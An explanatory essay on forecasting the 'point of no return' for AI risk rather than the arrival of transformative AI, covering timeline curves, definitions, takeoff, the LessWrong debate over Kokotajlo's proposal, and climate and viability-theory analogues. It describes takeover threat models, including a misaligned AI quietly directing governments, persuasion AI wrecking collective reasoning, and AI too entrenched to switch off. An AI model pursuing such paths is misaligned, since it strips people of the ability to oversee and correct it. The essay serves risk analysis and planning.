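# Forecasting when humans lose control over AI, rather than when transformative AI arrives

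## What AI timelines forecast and what a point of no return is

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) usually predict when AI will gain some ability or have some effect. For example, a forecaster may give the year when machines can do any job that people now do at a desk, or when the world economy starts to grow several times faster than it does today. People in the field call such a forecast an AI timeline. Those who fear that advanced AI could end in catastrophe want timelines so that they know how long they have to prepare. In October 2020, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that they should instead forecast the point of no return, the time after which people can no longer do much about the danger.

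### A timeline is a curve

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone. For each future year, the forecaster gives the chance that AI will have reached the milestone by then. This chance never falls from one year to the next, and it levels off at 100%, or lower if the forecaster thinks AI may never reach the milestone. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI risk, gave his timeline in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021) as at least 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100. As the title suggests, he meant these figures more as limits on reasonable opinion than as a best guess at the year. He could sympathise with someone who said 40 or 50% by 2036, but not with someone who said 5%.

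Most such curves have a long tail on the late side, since AI cannot arrive before today and might take a very long time. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that the milestone comes within 5 years, 50% within 15 and 90% within 45. Her median, the date by which she thinks it as likely as not, is 15 years away. Her 80% interval runs from 5 to 45 years, which leaves a 20% chance that the milestone falls outside it. If the curve is lognormal (meaning that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve), the most likely single moment is about 7 years away, though she puts only about 20% on the milestone having come by then. The long tail raises the average waiting time to nearly 22 years. Her "timeline" could therefore mean 7, 15 or 22 years, depending on whether it refers to the peak, the median or the average.

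In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord dislikes single-number forecasts because people misread them. Academics may hope that people hear a named year as a median, but most people, he writes, hear it as the moment when they may start complaining that nothing has happened. Preparing only for the most likely period is a worse mistake, because it leaves planners with no hedge against an early arrival and no plan for using the extra time if AI comes late. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends that reports of expert surveys give at least two points on the cumulative probability curve, not just the year at which it crosses 50%.

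The curves are wide because nobody knows much about the quantities behind them. In a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then also at Open Philanthropy, used the human brain as a yardstick to estimate how much computation it would take to train one AI model that could transform the economy if companies ran copies of it everywhere. She then estimated when somebody could afford that much computation. Her estimate of the amount needed alone spanned about 22 orders of magnitude, she told the interviewer Daniel Filan (2021).

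In 2020, Ajeya Cotra's median date for transformative AI was 2050. By the time of the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), she had moved it to about 2040, mainly because she had come to think AI could speed up AI research just by being very good at writing software, without first learning new things as quickly as people do. A timeline describes a forecaster's uncertainty, so it can shift by a decade when the forecaster changes her mind.

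Cotra also told Filan that her employer, Open Philanthropy, wanted the forecast to help it decide what to fund. It would put more money into AI relative to other causes if there was a plausible case, with a probability in the tens of percent, for this kind of AI within 10 to 20 years. It could then also make specific plans, because it could guess which institutions would build the systems and with what designs. If there had been no plausible case for anything within 30 years, she would have leaned towards projects that take a generation to produce results, such as work with high-school students. She was in effect sorting projects by lead time, the time between starting a project and its having an effect. Ord applies the same reasoning to writing a book, which he thinks needs about five years.

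### Transformative AI

Karnofsky and Cotra forecast when transformative AI will arrive. Karnofsky defined it in Open Philanthropy's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a bigger one. The definition depends only on the size of the change, so the AI doesn't have to be conscious or able to do everything a person can. A system that was good only at science would qualify if it was good enough to set off such a transition.

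Since the comparison leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed test, which AI can pass in any of three ways:

- It can do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It can do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its wages, at roughly the cost of human workers.
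- It can drive the transition directly, for instance as surveillance technology or autonomous weapons.

He admitted that this was still far from precise, and that passing the test doesn't strictly imply meeting the first definition, or the reverse.

Readers tended to imagine a smaller change than "transformative AI" was meant to describe. Business writers had been promising a "fourth industrial revolution" for years, and to many people the new term sounded like more of the same. Muehlhauser tried to correct them in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* by charting six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. These measures changed much more after the first industrial revolution than they did because of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. The chart shows the scale of the change, but it doesn't provide a test for whether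 AI is transformative. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) criticizes Karnofsky's definition on the same grounds, arguing that even with his examples, it is far from obvious what it would mean for an advance in AI to cause change comparable to the industrial revolution.

By Cotra's account, world economic growth rose tenfold, from roughly 0.1% a year before the industrial revolution to roughly 1% a year after it. She therefore defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster than it does now if people used it wherever doing so was profitable.

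The measure here is gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) projected in April that it would grow 3.1% in 2026, and Quartz (2026) reported that the fund lowered its projection to 3.0% in July. At 3% a year, the economy doubles in a little over 23 years and is about a third bigger after ten. At 30%, it doubles in about two years and eight months and is nearly fourteen times its starting size after ten years.

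Cotra's definition assumes profitable use, but whoever builds such a system may prefer to keep it for a military advantage, as she pointed out to the Future of Life Institute, and then the growth might never appear. Transformative AI in her sense is therefore a capability, measured by the economic effect it would have, and it could exist for some time while the world economy is still growing at 3%. Filan raised a different concern, that a definition based on impact doesn't describe the system itself. Cotra agreed that this was a drawback and said that she and her colleagues used more concrete pictures of the system when thinking about strategy.

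Economists have since adopted the term and changed its definition. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *ETAI White Paper* (2024) keeps Karnofsky's comparison with the two revolutions but assumes a much faster transition. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) and *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) share a stricter definition, under which machines can do every economically valuable task better than humans, without human help. By the first paper's reasoning, output could then grow almost as fast as the world's stock of computing power, which has historically grown 20 to 30% a year. This is close to Cotra's number, though the argument is quite different. In *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* (2025), Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek say they asked their contributors to assume AI like the "country of geniuses in a data center" described by Dario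 Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic.

Two people can therefore disagree about when transformative AI will come because they define it differently. AI that could cheaply do the work that earns 60% of the world's wages, but no other work, would pass Karnofsky's detailed test but not the economists' stricter one.

### Takeoff and takeover

These definitions don't specify how fast AI would keep improving after it reaches human level. Forecasters call the progress from roughly human level to far beyond it takeoff, and they disagree about whether it would take days, years or decades. The case for a fast takeoff begins with AI that can do AI research. Developers run many copies of it, the copies find ways to make AI more efficient, and the same chips can then run more copies. Whether this loop continues depends on the returns to research, as the careers organisation 80,000 Hours explains in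 *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. If doubling the number of digital researchers yields enough improvement to double it again, the process speeds up until it reaches some other limit, but if it yields less, the process fizzles out.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has suggested measuring takeoff speed by gross world product. He defines takeoff as slow if the world economy doubles within four years (growth of about 19% a year) before it first doubles within one year. Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that economic growth is a poor guide to what people should care about when forecasting AI.

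If takeoff goes far enough, it ends in superintelligence, which is AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. This is close to the definition in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which Karnofsky quotes when he explains why his own term, "transformative AI", is broader.

All of this is more alarming because AI may be misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its developers intended. Developers train these systems by something like trial and error rather than writing the goals in by hand, so they can create a mismatch without knowing it.

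AI takeover, the outcome that people in this debate fear most, means that AI systems hold effective control of the world against human wishes, whether or not anyone has noticed. It could involve robot armies or an AI that quietly directs the people who appear to govern.

### The last moment to act

Suppose a family has a flight abroad on 1 August, but their passports have expired and new ones take six weeks to issue. They would miss the flight on 1 August, but the last day they can prevent that is 20 June. Nothing happens on 20 June to alert them, and a calendar with only the flight marked on it doesn't show the deadline. If they remember on 10 July, they are already too late, even though the flight is still three weeks away.

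The earlier date is also harder to know. If the office offers a one-week service, the last day moves to 25 July. If nobody can tell the family how long the queue is, they don't know their last day, even though the flight date is on their ticket.

The point of no return (PONR) is the time after which a given group can no longer significantly reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. The PONR is AI-induced if its cause is AI rather than something else, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic.

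Ord comes close to this idea when he chooses his own milestone. He defines transformative AI, roughly, as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, and he picks that threshold because people will mostly want their plans to have had their effect before AI crosses it. But his milestone is still a level of capability, and people might lose their chance to affect the outcome well before AI reaches that level, or keep that chance for a while afterwards. In a comment on Karnofsky's 2021 post, Kokotajlo forecast the two dates separately, expecting transformative AI to follow an AI-induced point of no return within five years, and possibly within five seconds.

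The disagreement is over which date to forecast. A milestone such as transformative AI has the advantage that people can test systems and look at growth figures to argue about whether it has arrived. If Kokotajlo is right, the point of no return is more useful to anyone making plans. But it may attract as little attention as 20 June did, and its date depends on what people could still have done. It is unclear whether anyone can forecast such a date.

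## The proposal to forecast the point of no return, and whether there is one date to find

Kokotajlo wrote his 2020 post because he kept having to explain the same point. When people discussed AI timelines and their careers, they usually reasoned that if AI will take over soon, nobody should start a plan that takes many years to produce results. Kokotajlo accepted this reasoning but thought it used the wrong date. People tend to picture a takeover as AI systems in firm political control, ordering humans about and monopolising violence, but it could be too late to help long before then. The date that matters for the plan is "the day we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". He thought this day might come years before the milestones that forecasters usually watch for, such as the world economy doubling within four years or a company deploying superhuman AGI (artificial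 general intelligence, which can handle roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can).

He called the idea obvious but underappreciated. If AI takes over in 2040 but nobody can prevent it after 2034, a research project that produces results in 2037 comes too late to help, though it would look worthwhile to someone who had forecast only the takeover.

Kokotajlo words the idea in several ways that aren't equivalent. He also describes the point of no return as the date when it is too late to change the direction of events, and as the date when "we" have significantly less influence over the future than before. Suppose a group could have cut the chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points by starting in 2020, and could still cut it by 10 by starting in 2030. By 2030 the group has much less influence, but it is hardly too late. The wording about ability, taken literally, would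 also cover success. If someone solved the whole problem tomorrow, the group would lose its ability to reduce the risk because there would be none left, but Kokotajlo obviously means losing that ability through failure.

He found the same idea in Toby Ord, whose March 2020 book *The Precipice* is about existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its potential in some other way. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord put the chance of such a catastrophe this century at one in six. His figure includes cases where the damage comes later. For example, the climate could pass a point of no return this century and bring down civilisation in a later one. Ord dates a catastrophe to the last moment when people could have done something about it. With an asteroid, that is the last moment when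 someone could have launched a mission to deflect it, begun to store enough food, or started work on food substitutes, even though the asteroid hasn't yet killed anyone.

Ord has all of humanity in mind, though, while Kokotajlo's "we" is the much smaller group of people who worry about AI. Humanity might still be able to stop a dangerous AI project even when that group can no longer persuade others to do so. The group's point of no return can therefore come before humanity's but not after it, because humanity can do anything the group can.

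### Three ways to be too late

Kokotajlo gives three examples in which people run out of chances to keep control before any AI holds power. In one, a developer has built a superhuman AI agent but keeps it "in its box", where it can't yet act on the outside world. Nobody knows how to align it with its developers' goals. Other developers will soon build and deploy their own version, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger. The only thing that could oppose their misaligned AI is the first developer's AI, which is also misaligned. The AI's conquest might still take years, but Kokotajlo thinks people have already lost their chance to prevent it.

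Another example involves no superhuman system. Narrow AI systems, each good at a limited range of tasks, have spread through the economy and are starting to speed up its growth. They are improving much faster than the techniques for keeping them safe. So much money depends on them that political opposition defeats every attempt to slow AI development or keep AI out of positions of power. The people who worried about AI wish they had done more safety research earlier, or had built a political movement while the opposition was weaker. A forecaster who watches gross world product might still be waiting for transformative AI, since growth has only begun to pick up.

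The remaining example needs the least capable AI. The AI is good at persuasion and not much else, but that is enough to wreck what Kokotajlo calls collective epistemology, a society's ability to work out together what is true. Every question becomes tribal, and the factions with the most money and data have the best persuasion tools. Their topics take up all the attention of AI companies and governments, leaving none for AI risk. In a variant, the damage is to the people who work on AI risk. Their community breaks up, or its members get worse at finding the truth and choosing good plans.

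In all of these stories, people could still switch off every existing AI on the day it becomes too late, but they can no longer get the right people to act. That loss is much more final in some stories than in others. If several rivals are months away from deploying a superhuman agent, there is little time for anything to change. But voters who profit from AI could turn against it after a bad accident, and Kokotajlo gives no reason why a society that had stopped reasoning well couldn't recover. So the story about profitable AI and the one about persuasion both depend on an extra assumption, that dangerous AI will arrive before the politics improves.

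Kokotajlo later distinguished AI-induced points of no return from others. Arguments about AI timelines and takeoff speeds concern the AI-induced kind, he wrote, but someone deciding whether to go to graduate school should also think about when a nuclear war or a pandemic might come. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, and AI made up more than half of his total. These estimates don't transfer directly to Kokotajlo's question, because a nuclear war that fell far short of ending civilisation could still scatter the people who work on AI risk and destroy the institutions they work through. It could also set AI back by years and give the survivors more time.

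### The falling ball

Kokotajlo posted *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* on LessWrong, a forum whose users review older posts each year. One reviewer granted that anyone who wants to prevent an outcome has to act before it happens. But the reviewer objected in the comments that Kokotajlo wrote about the point of no return as though it were a feature of the world, when it is a feature of somebody's planning. LessWrong users call this mistake the mind projection fallacy.

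The reviewer illustrated the objection with a falling ball. Take a ball that weighs 1 kg and starts from rest. Gravity adds 9.8 metres per second to its speed every second, so its momentum (mass times velocity) grows by 9.8 kg m/s every second. When does it become too late to stop the ball from hitting the ground? There is no answer until someone says how they mean to stop it. Suppose they have a net that can hold anything with a momentum of up to 49 kg m/s. The ball reaches that momentum after 5 seconds, and from then on it will tear through the net. If the net can hold 98 kg m/s, they have 10 seconds. (The reviewer gave the net's limit in units of force, but the force of gravity on the ball doesn't change as it falls, so the sum only works with momentum.)

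If the ball falls from a height of one kilometre and air resistance is negligible, it lands after a little over 14 seconds with a momentum of 140 kg m/s. For this same fall, the point of no return comes about 9 seconds before landing for the owner of the weaker net and about 4 seconds before landing for the owner of the stronger one. Someone whose net could hold 150 kg m/s would have no point of no return before the ball lands.

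This is a problem for anyone who hopes to plan around the date. The reviewer pointed out how odd it would be to find out when "we ball risk reducers" lose our chance and then use the answer to decide how strong a net to buy, since the answer depends on the net. Similarly, a donor choosing between technical research and a political campaign can't find the point of no return first and choose afterwards, because the date depends on what the research or the campaign could achieve.

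This circularity is less of a problem than it seems. The ball's momentum depends on how long it has been falling, so a planner can calculate either from the other. If the people with the net can't get there until the ball has been falling for 7 seconds, they need a net that can absorb at least 68.6 kg m/s of momentum. An organisation that can't start work on AI before 2032 could similarly ask what capabilities it would need by then to make a difference, without a single date that holds for everybody.

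Ord's asteroid example works the same way. Suppose astronomers find an asteroid that will strike at the start of 2060, and any one of three responses would save humanity. Deflecting it takes 15 years, developing food substitutes takes 10 and filling the granaries takes 5, so the last dates to start are 2045, 2050 and 2055. Humanity's point of no return is the latest of these, 2055, but a space agency that can only launch deflection missions reaches its own in 2045. The dates also depend on technology. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues he was surprised to learn that none of the known ways to deflect an asteroid would work on one big enough to threaten an existential catastrophe. An asteroid 10 kilometres across has a thousand times the mass of one 1 kilometre across, so it is a thousand times harder to push. With present methods, the space agency could never deflect an asteroid that size, so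 it would have no last date to start unless engineers invented something better.

Kokotajlo told the reviewer that he agreed with all of this. He said he had never thought the point of no return was an objective fact, and had written that it was relative to a "we", a group with some current influence that could shrink drastically. Another commenter thought the opening sentence dealt with the problem, since it defines the date by an ability that "we" lose. But naming the group settles only whose ability matters, and leaves open what means they have to act.

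The list of possible actions can also be too broad. One commenter noted that if "could" covers everything physically possible, there is basically never a point of no return, because somebody could always type in the source code of a safe superintelligence. Nobody knows what to type, so a useful list has to be limited to what the group knows how to do or could learn in time.

### Influence that drains away over decades

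The reviewer also argued that even if everyone agreed on a group and a list of actions, there probably wouldn't be an identifiable moment when influence over the future runs out, because that influence is so complicated. If there were such a moment, it would be a surprising fact that somebody should explain.

The reviewer argued that anyone as pessimistic as Kokotajlo should think most of the loss has already happened. People lost some of their chance when OpenAI launched. They had lost some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't drop everything to work on AI alignment, and more in the nineteenth century, because Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers, and Samuel Butler, who wrote about machines evolving, were two different people. The reviewer's list went back to the ancient Greeks, who failed to discover natural selection. Kokotajlo did write that control might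 slip away over several years and might have started to do so already, but the reviewer felt that he had added this as an afterthought, when gradual loss was the reality and the single date at best an approximation.

Kokotajlo answered that he meant to measure the loss relative to the influence people have now. They may have had far more five years ago, but the point of no return is when what little they have left "mostly dries up". This answers the examples of Wiener and the Greeks, because people planning today can't use the influence that people had in 1960.

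But it doesn't always produce a date. Suppose a group's influence is the number of percentage points it could take off the chance of catastrophe by doing its best from now on, and that this number halves every three years. If "mostly" means 90%, the group will have mostly lost its influence in almost exactly ten years. Someone who calculates the date in 2020 will therefore put the point of no return in 2030, but someone who calculates it in 2030 will put it in 2040, and the group never reaches it because it is always ten years away.

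A fixed threshold avoids this. If the group could take off 8 points in 2020, it will be down to 1 point in 2029, regardless of when the forecaster does the calculation. But the date then depends heavily on the threshold chosen. With a threshold of 2 points the date is 2026, and with half a point it is 2032.

If influence falls suddenly, these difficulties mostly disappear. If the group can take off 8 points in every year until 2030 and then, within a few months, almost none, anyone who calculates the date during the 2020s will get 2030 with any sensible threshold. Whether there is one date therefore depends on how steeply influence falls, which is an empirical question that careful definitions can't settle. Of Kokotajlo's examples, the superhuman agent in its box comes closest to a sudden fall, since rivals are about to deploy their own. He describes a gradual decline in the cases where the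 obstacle is money or bad public reasoning.

Influence might also go up for a while. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the risk would be about one in three if people mostly kept ignoring it, and he halved that estimate because he expected them to respond. He thought that as AI and engineered pathogens came closer, there would be near misses and other signs that nobody could ignore. If he is right, people whose concerns about AI are ignored today may gain influence after the first serious accident. The point of no return is the last time a group falls below the threshold, so a group that falls below it this year may not have passed that point.

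### The date as a simplified model

One commenter defended Kokotajlo by treating the date as a toy model, a deliberately simple picture. The commenter compared it to the film *Armageddon*, where the crew must blow up the asteroid early enough for it to miss the Earth, so the deadline for acting comes before the impact. The commenter agreed that a single point in time doesn't make literal sense for AI, but argued that people who assume they will keep their influence until the day an AI kills them will make nonsensical plans. To plan better, they need a way to talk about the stages between now and then.

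The reviewer replied that they had no substantive disagreement, but thought an author offering a toy model should say so, especially when others are judging whether the post deserves to last. Kokotajlo was willing to add that statement, but he didn't think a paragraph or two on the difference between models and reality would have improved the post much, because he expected most readers to know it already.

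The defence is reasonable, and the reviewer's contrast between the two dates in the title is too strong. The reviewer sees the takeover as a physical event with a definite date, for instance when tiny machines take the Earth apart, while the point of no return depends on assumptions. That is true in the case of the tiny machines, but an AI could also take over by quietly directing the people who appear to govern. To say when it had gained effective control, a historian would have to judge whether those people could still have dismissed it, and by what means. The same kind of judgement makes the point of no return hard to date.

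### Hard and soft points of no return

Five years after Kokotajlo's post, Gabriel Alfour, who wants people to campaign for a pause in AI development, distinguished a hard point of no return from a soft one in *AI Timelines and Points of no return* (2025). Humanity passes the hard point when AI systems are powerful and intelligent enough to stop people from turning them off. It passes the soft point when people no longer want to turn them off, perhaps because the economy or the armed forces depend on them, or because people have fallen in love with them. Alfour thinks the soft point will probably come first and that it is about as difficult to recover from as the hard one. He also thinks people underrate it, particularly in the community around LessWrong.

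Kokotajlo's story about profitable AI is very close to Alfour's soft point. Kokotajlo's other two examples also come before the hard point, because in both, humans could still turn the machines off.

A commenter on Alfour's post brought up GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew when it released GPT-5 and then brought back for paying users because the public liked it. This shows that switching off a popular model can hurt a company, but it doesn't show that nobody would be willing to do it. The commenter would put the real point of no return later, when even the elites can no longer find out that an AI is misaligned, or can no longer act on what they find. By this standard, a government willing to turn off a dangerous system could still be too late if it couldn't learn that the system was dangerous.

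In the full essay, Alfour defines the soft point differently, as the point when people could still turn AI systems off in theory but there isn't enough geopolitical will left to do it. This drew the obvious objection that political will comes and goes. Governments that are unwilling to act this year may be willing in five years, and then unwilling again, so it is hard to see how political will could have a point of no return.

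Alfour blamed his own writing for the confusion. He had meant an irreversible condition in which everything has become "so captive" that governments have no independent will left. This answer is coherent, but it makes the soft point much harder to recognise. A lack of political will is fairly easy to observe at any given moment, but to know that it was permanent, an observer would need to be confident that no accident, election or change of leader could restore that will. Alfour's revised soft point also depends less on what people want than his first version did, because the public might badly want to turn the systems off and find that its government no longer could.

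He thinks some chances have already gone. In the past, he writes, a single G20 country could conceivably have prioritised banning the development of superintelligence, and any Western country could have decided to lead a collective fight against the big technology companies. He considers both almost inconceivable now. The commenter thought they were easy to imagine. Xi Jinping might decide that superintelligence has to be stopped, demand international negotiations and back the demand with a nuclear threat. In a democracy, opponents of AI might win an election after it had ruined the job market, although the commenter worried that four years is a very long time to wait for an election. Army officers might stage a coup and promise to stop AI. The head of an AI company might use a specialised system to seize a country with nuclear weapons and impose a freeze. The commenter found none of these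 scenarios pleasant and didn't claim that any would succeed.

Alfour and the commenter are partly talking about different people. In the scenarios, the actors who may still have a chance are heads of state, angry electorates, soldiers and one very ambitious executive. Kokotajlo's "we" means the people trying to reduce AI risk. They can't order a nuclear threat and may not be able to persuade anyone who can. Their point of no return may already have passed even if Xi Jinping's is still years away. A date is meaningful only if the forecaster specifies the group, the actions open to it, and how much influence counts as significant. Otherwise, two forecasters who give different years may just have different people in mind. Kokotajlo's proposal survives the objections in this narrower form, and the point of no return remains a better guide for planning than the date of the takeover.

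## How a last date for action is calculated when the dynamics are known

*The point of no return for climate action* (Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues, 2018) calculates how long governments could wait before cutting emissions and still limit global warming in 2100. The point of no return is the last year in which starting a chosen policy still gives at least a chosen probability of meeting a target temperature. It was 2035 for a target of 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures, a probability of 67% and a policy that raises the share of renewable energy by 2 percentage points a year.

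### From a policy to a probability

The calculation begins with emissions, which grow by 1% a year until the policy starts. From then on, two shares rise by the same amount each year. One is the share of energy that comes from carbon-free sources, which starts at 14%. The other is the share of the remaining fossil emissions that people capture and store, which starts at zero. If m is the carbon-free share, a is the captured share and E₀ sets the initial scale, emissions in year t are

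E(t) = E₀ × e^(0.01t) × (1 − a(t)) × (1 − m(t))

Under the "moderate" policy, both shares rise by 2 points a year, so the carbon-free share reaches 100% in 43 years. Under the "fast" policy, they rise by 5 points a year, and the carbon-free share reaches 100% in a little over 17 years. Aengenheyster and colleagues also included an "extreme" policy, under which emissions stop overnight. This is impossible in practice, but it gives an upper bound on what cutting emissions could achieve.

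The next equations convert emissions into a concentration of carbon dioxide. In the model, about 22% of each tonne emitted stays in the air permanently, and the rest leaves over three timescales of roughly 4, 37 and 394 years. The heating effect depends on the logarithm of the concentration, so each doubling adds the same amount of heating. Temperature responds to the heating partly within a few years and partly over centuries.

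The model so far gives one temperature for each policy, but calculating a probability requires a range of temperatures. Aengenheyster and colleagues estimated that range from a few dozen simulations by the world's main climate models, treating each simulation as an equally likely future. They added random terms to their own equations so that the results varied about as much as the simulations did. They could then run the model thousands of times for a given starting year and count how many runs ended below 2°C in 2100.

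The model also gives a carbon budget, the total that people can emit from 2015 onwards. For a 67% chance of staying below 2°C, the budget is 424 billion tonnes of carbon. The last date for action also depends on how fast a policy cuts emissions. If governments started in 2025, total emissions since 2015 would reach 335 billion tonnes under the moderate policy, 183 under the fast one and 109 if emissions stopped at once. A slower policy uses more of the budget after it begins, so it has to begin earlier.

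### One model, many dates

The table gives the points of no return that Aengenheyster and colleagues found when nobody removes carbon dioxide from the air.

| Target and probability | Moderate policy | Fast policy | Immediate stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C, 50% | 2040 | 2050 | 2056 |
| 2°C, 67% | 2035 | 2045 | 2051 |
| 2°C, 95% | 2022 | 2032 | 2038 |
| 1.5°C, 50% | 2022 | 2032 | 2038 |
| 1.5°C, 67% | 2018 | 2027 | 2034 |
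| 1.5°C, 95% | already passed | 2016 | 2022 |

For the 2°C target alone, the dates range from 2022 to 2056, although the physics is the same in every case. Removing large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air would add 6 to 10 years.

Errors in the physics change the date less than these choices do. When Aengenheyster and colleagues changed the model's parameters by 10%, most of the dates moved by four years or less. Changing the factor that accounts for other greenhouse gases caused the biggest shift, eight years, which is more than the "at most a few years" stated in their abstract. They thought their dates might be slightly optimistic, partly because the model treats those gases simply.

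Uncertainty about the climate makes the deadline much earlier for anyone who wants to be safe. Without the random terms, the moderate policy has to start by 2038 to keep warming below 2°C. When they are included, a 95% chance of staying below 2°C requires starting by 2022, 16 years earlier.

The least certain input is how fast people can act. The carbon-free share rose from 13.55% in 2005 to 14% in 2015, less than 0.05 points a year. The "moderate" policy of 2 points a year is more than 40 times faster. Rick van der Ploeg, a co-author, acknowledged in the European Geosciences Union's *Deadline for climate action* that even this policy would be a large change. Climate models can't determine whether it is politically possible, and if it isn't, the deadline is earlier than 2035.

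A modeller can also go wrong by assuming that people directly control something they can only influence. *On determining the point of no return in climate change* (van Zalinge, Feng and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper that developed the method, first assumed that governments could control the concentration of greenhouse gases directly. On a middling path for future emissions, the point of no return was 2055. When the paper assumed that governments could only cut emissions, it was 2026. The paper attributes the difference to the delay before lower emissions reduce the concentration. Its climate model was too crude for either date to be taken seriously, but a gap of nearly 30 years is a good reason to model what people can actually do.

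### States from which no action helps

Viability theory, a branch of control theory developed by the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin and his collaborators, puts the idea in a general form. For example, a robot might be 5 metres from a wall and rolling towards it at 2 metres per second, with brakes that can slow it by 1 metre per second every second. It needs 2 metres to stop (its speed squared divided by twice its braking rate), so it can travel 3 more metres before it has to brake. It will cover that distance in 1.5 seconds, whereas it would take 2.5 seconds to hit the wall without braking. If it starts braking any later than 1.5 seconds from now, it will crash. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) uses the term "inevitable collision states" for states in which a crash can no longer be avoided.

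To generalise this, let x be the state of the system (here the robot's distance and speed), let u be the action that somebody is taking, and let the rule dx/dt = f(x, u) say how the state changes. Let K be the set of acceptable states. The viability kernel of K is

Viab(K) = {x₀ in K : for some choice of actions u(t), x(t) stays in K for all t ≥ 0}

The kernel is the set of states from which some available course of action avoids the bad region forever. For the robot, it contains every combination of distance and speed that leaves the robot room to stop. If nobody acts, the system reaches its point of no return when it leaves the kernel, which may be long before it leaves K. Better brakes make the kernel bigger and so leave more time to act, just as a stronger net left more time to catch the falling ball.

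Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016), in *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, used viability theory to sort states by how much people can still do about them. They compare humanity to people in a boat on a river that runs through sunny and dark country. The current carries the boat along unless the people row, and in some places it is too strong to row against. In the "shelters" they can stop rowing and stay in the sun forever. The shelters lie inside a larger "manageable region", the viability kernel of the sunny country, where they can also stay in the sun forever but may have to keep rowing. In an "abyss" they can't avoid ending up in the dark for good, even if they are still in the sun. If Kokotajlo is right that the point of no return comes before an AI takeover, people will spend the time between the two in the sunny part of an abyss.

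The river has more than one point of no return. A boat that leaves the manageable region must enter the dark at some point but may be able to come back out, whereas a boat in an abyss will eventually be lost. For human extinction the two boundaries are the same, because extinction is permanent. For warming they differ, because the temperature could go above 2°C and fall again. Aengenheyster and colleagues checked only the temperature in 2100, so their dates allow such an overshoot. Van Zalinge and colleagues limited the length of the overshoot in a very simple climate model. The point of no return was 2071 if they allowed no overshoot, 2088 with 20 years and 2116 with 50.

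Being outside the kernel is final only as long as the problem stays the same. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) lists the ways to change the problem: people can accept states they had ruled out, find a more effective action, or change how the system behaves.

### The definition with probabilities

In practice nobody can guarantee that an action will work, so the definition needs probabilities. Let A be the set of actions open to a group, and let P(a, s) be the probability of avoiding the catastrophe if the group starts action a at time s. Let β be the lowest probability of success that the group will accept. The climate scientists' point of no return is then

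T = the latest s at which the best action in A gives P(a, s) ≥ β

The methods section of Aengenheyster and colleagues' paper instead defines the date as the earliest starting year that is too late to succeed. The two definitions usually give dates only a year apart, but the gap can be larger if waiting ever helps. Van Zalinge and colleagues found a case where waiting helped, because one of their paths for future emissions already included such fast cuts that switching to their standard policy early made the warming worse.

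This formula doesn't quite match Kokotajlo's date, which depends on how much difference a group's actions make. If P₀ is the probability of avoiding the catastrophe when the group does nothing, and ε is the smallest improvement that counts as significant, his date is

T = the latest s at which the best action in A gives P(a, s) − P₀ ≥ ε

The two dates can be far apart. In the climate model, the chance that the moderate policy keeps warming below 2°C falls gradually, from 95% if it starts in 2022 to 67% in 2035 and 47% in 2040. The deadline is 2035 only because the chance then drops below the level that Aengenheyster and colleagues chose. Without strong cuts, warming of more than 2°C is very likely, so governments that started in 2040 could still reduce the risk by tens of percentage points. They would be five years past the climate scientists' deadline but still before Kokotajlo's.

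Computing the whole viability kernel is usually infeasible. The computation grows so quickly with the number of variables that, as van Zalinge and colleagues explain, researchers have managed it only for systems with a few variables. The climate scientists avoided this problem by simulating a handful of policies rather than searching every possible one. Their dates are therefore deadlines for those policies, and a better policy might still work later.

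### What is missing for AI

A forecaster would need four things to do the same for AI: a model of how the situation develops, a list of possible actions and their speeds, a threshold that defines the catastrophe, and a maximum acceptable probability of crossing it.

No existing model of AI development comes close to connecting what people do with whether they stay in control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, express the problem as a gap between AI's capabilities and people's capacity to control it. They concede that neither has an agreed measure, and that the gap gives no safety threshold or probability of catastrophe. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) goes further and models a race between AI capabilities and oversight. In this model, moving a fixed share of researchers to oversight changes the dates, but except in a borderline case it doesn't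 change whether oversight keeps up in the long run. The long-run outcome depends on how quickly oversight research runs into diminishing returns, which the paper recommends measuring. The paper also warns that treating the ratio of oversight to capability as a measure of safety is an assumption.

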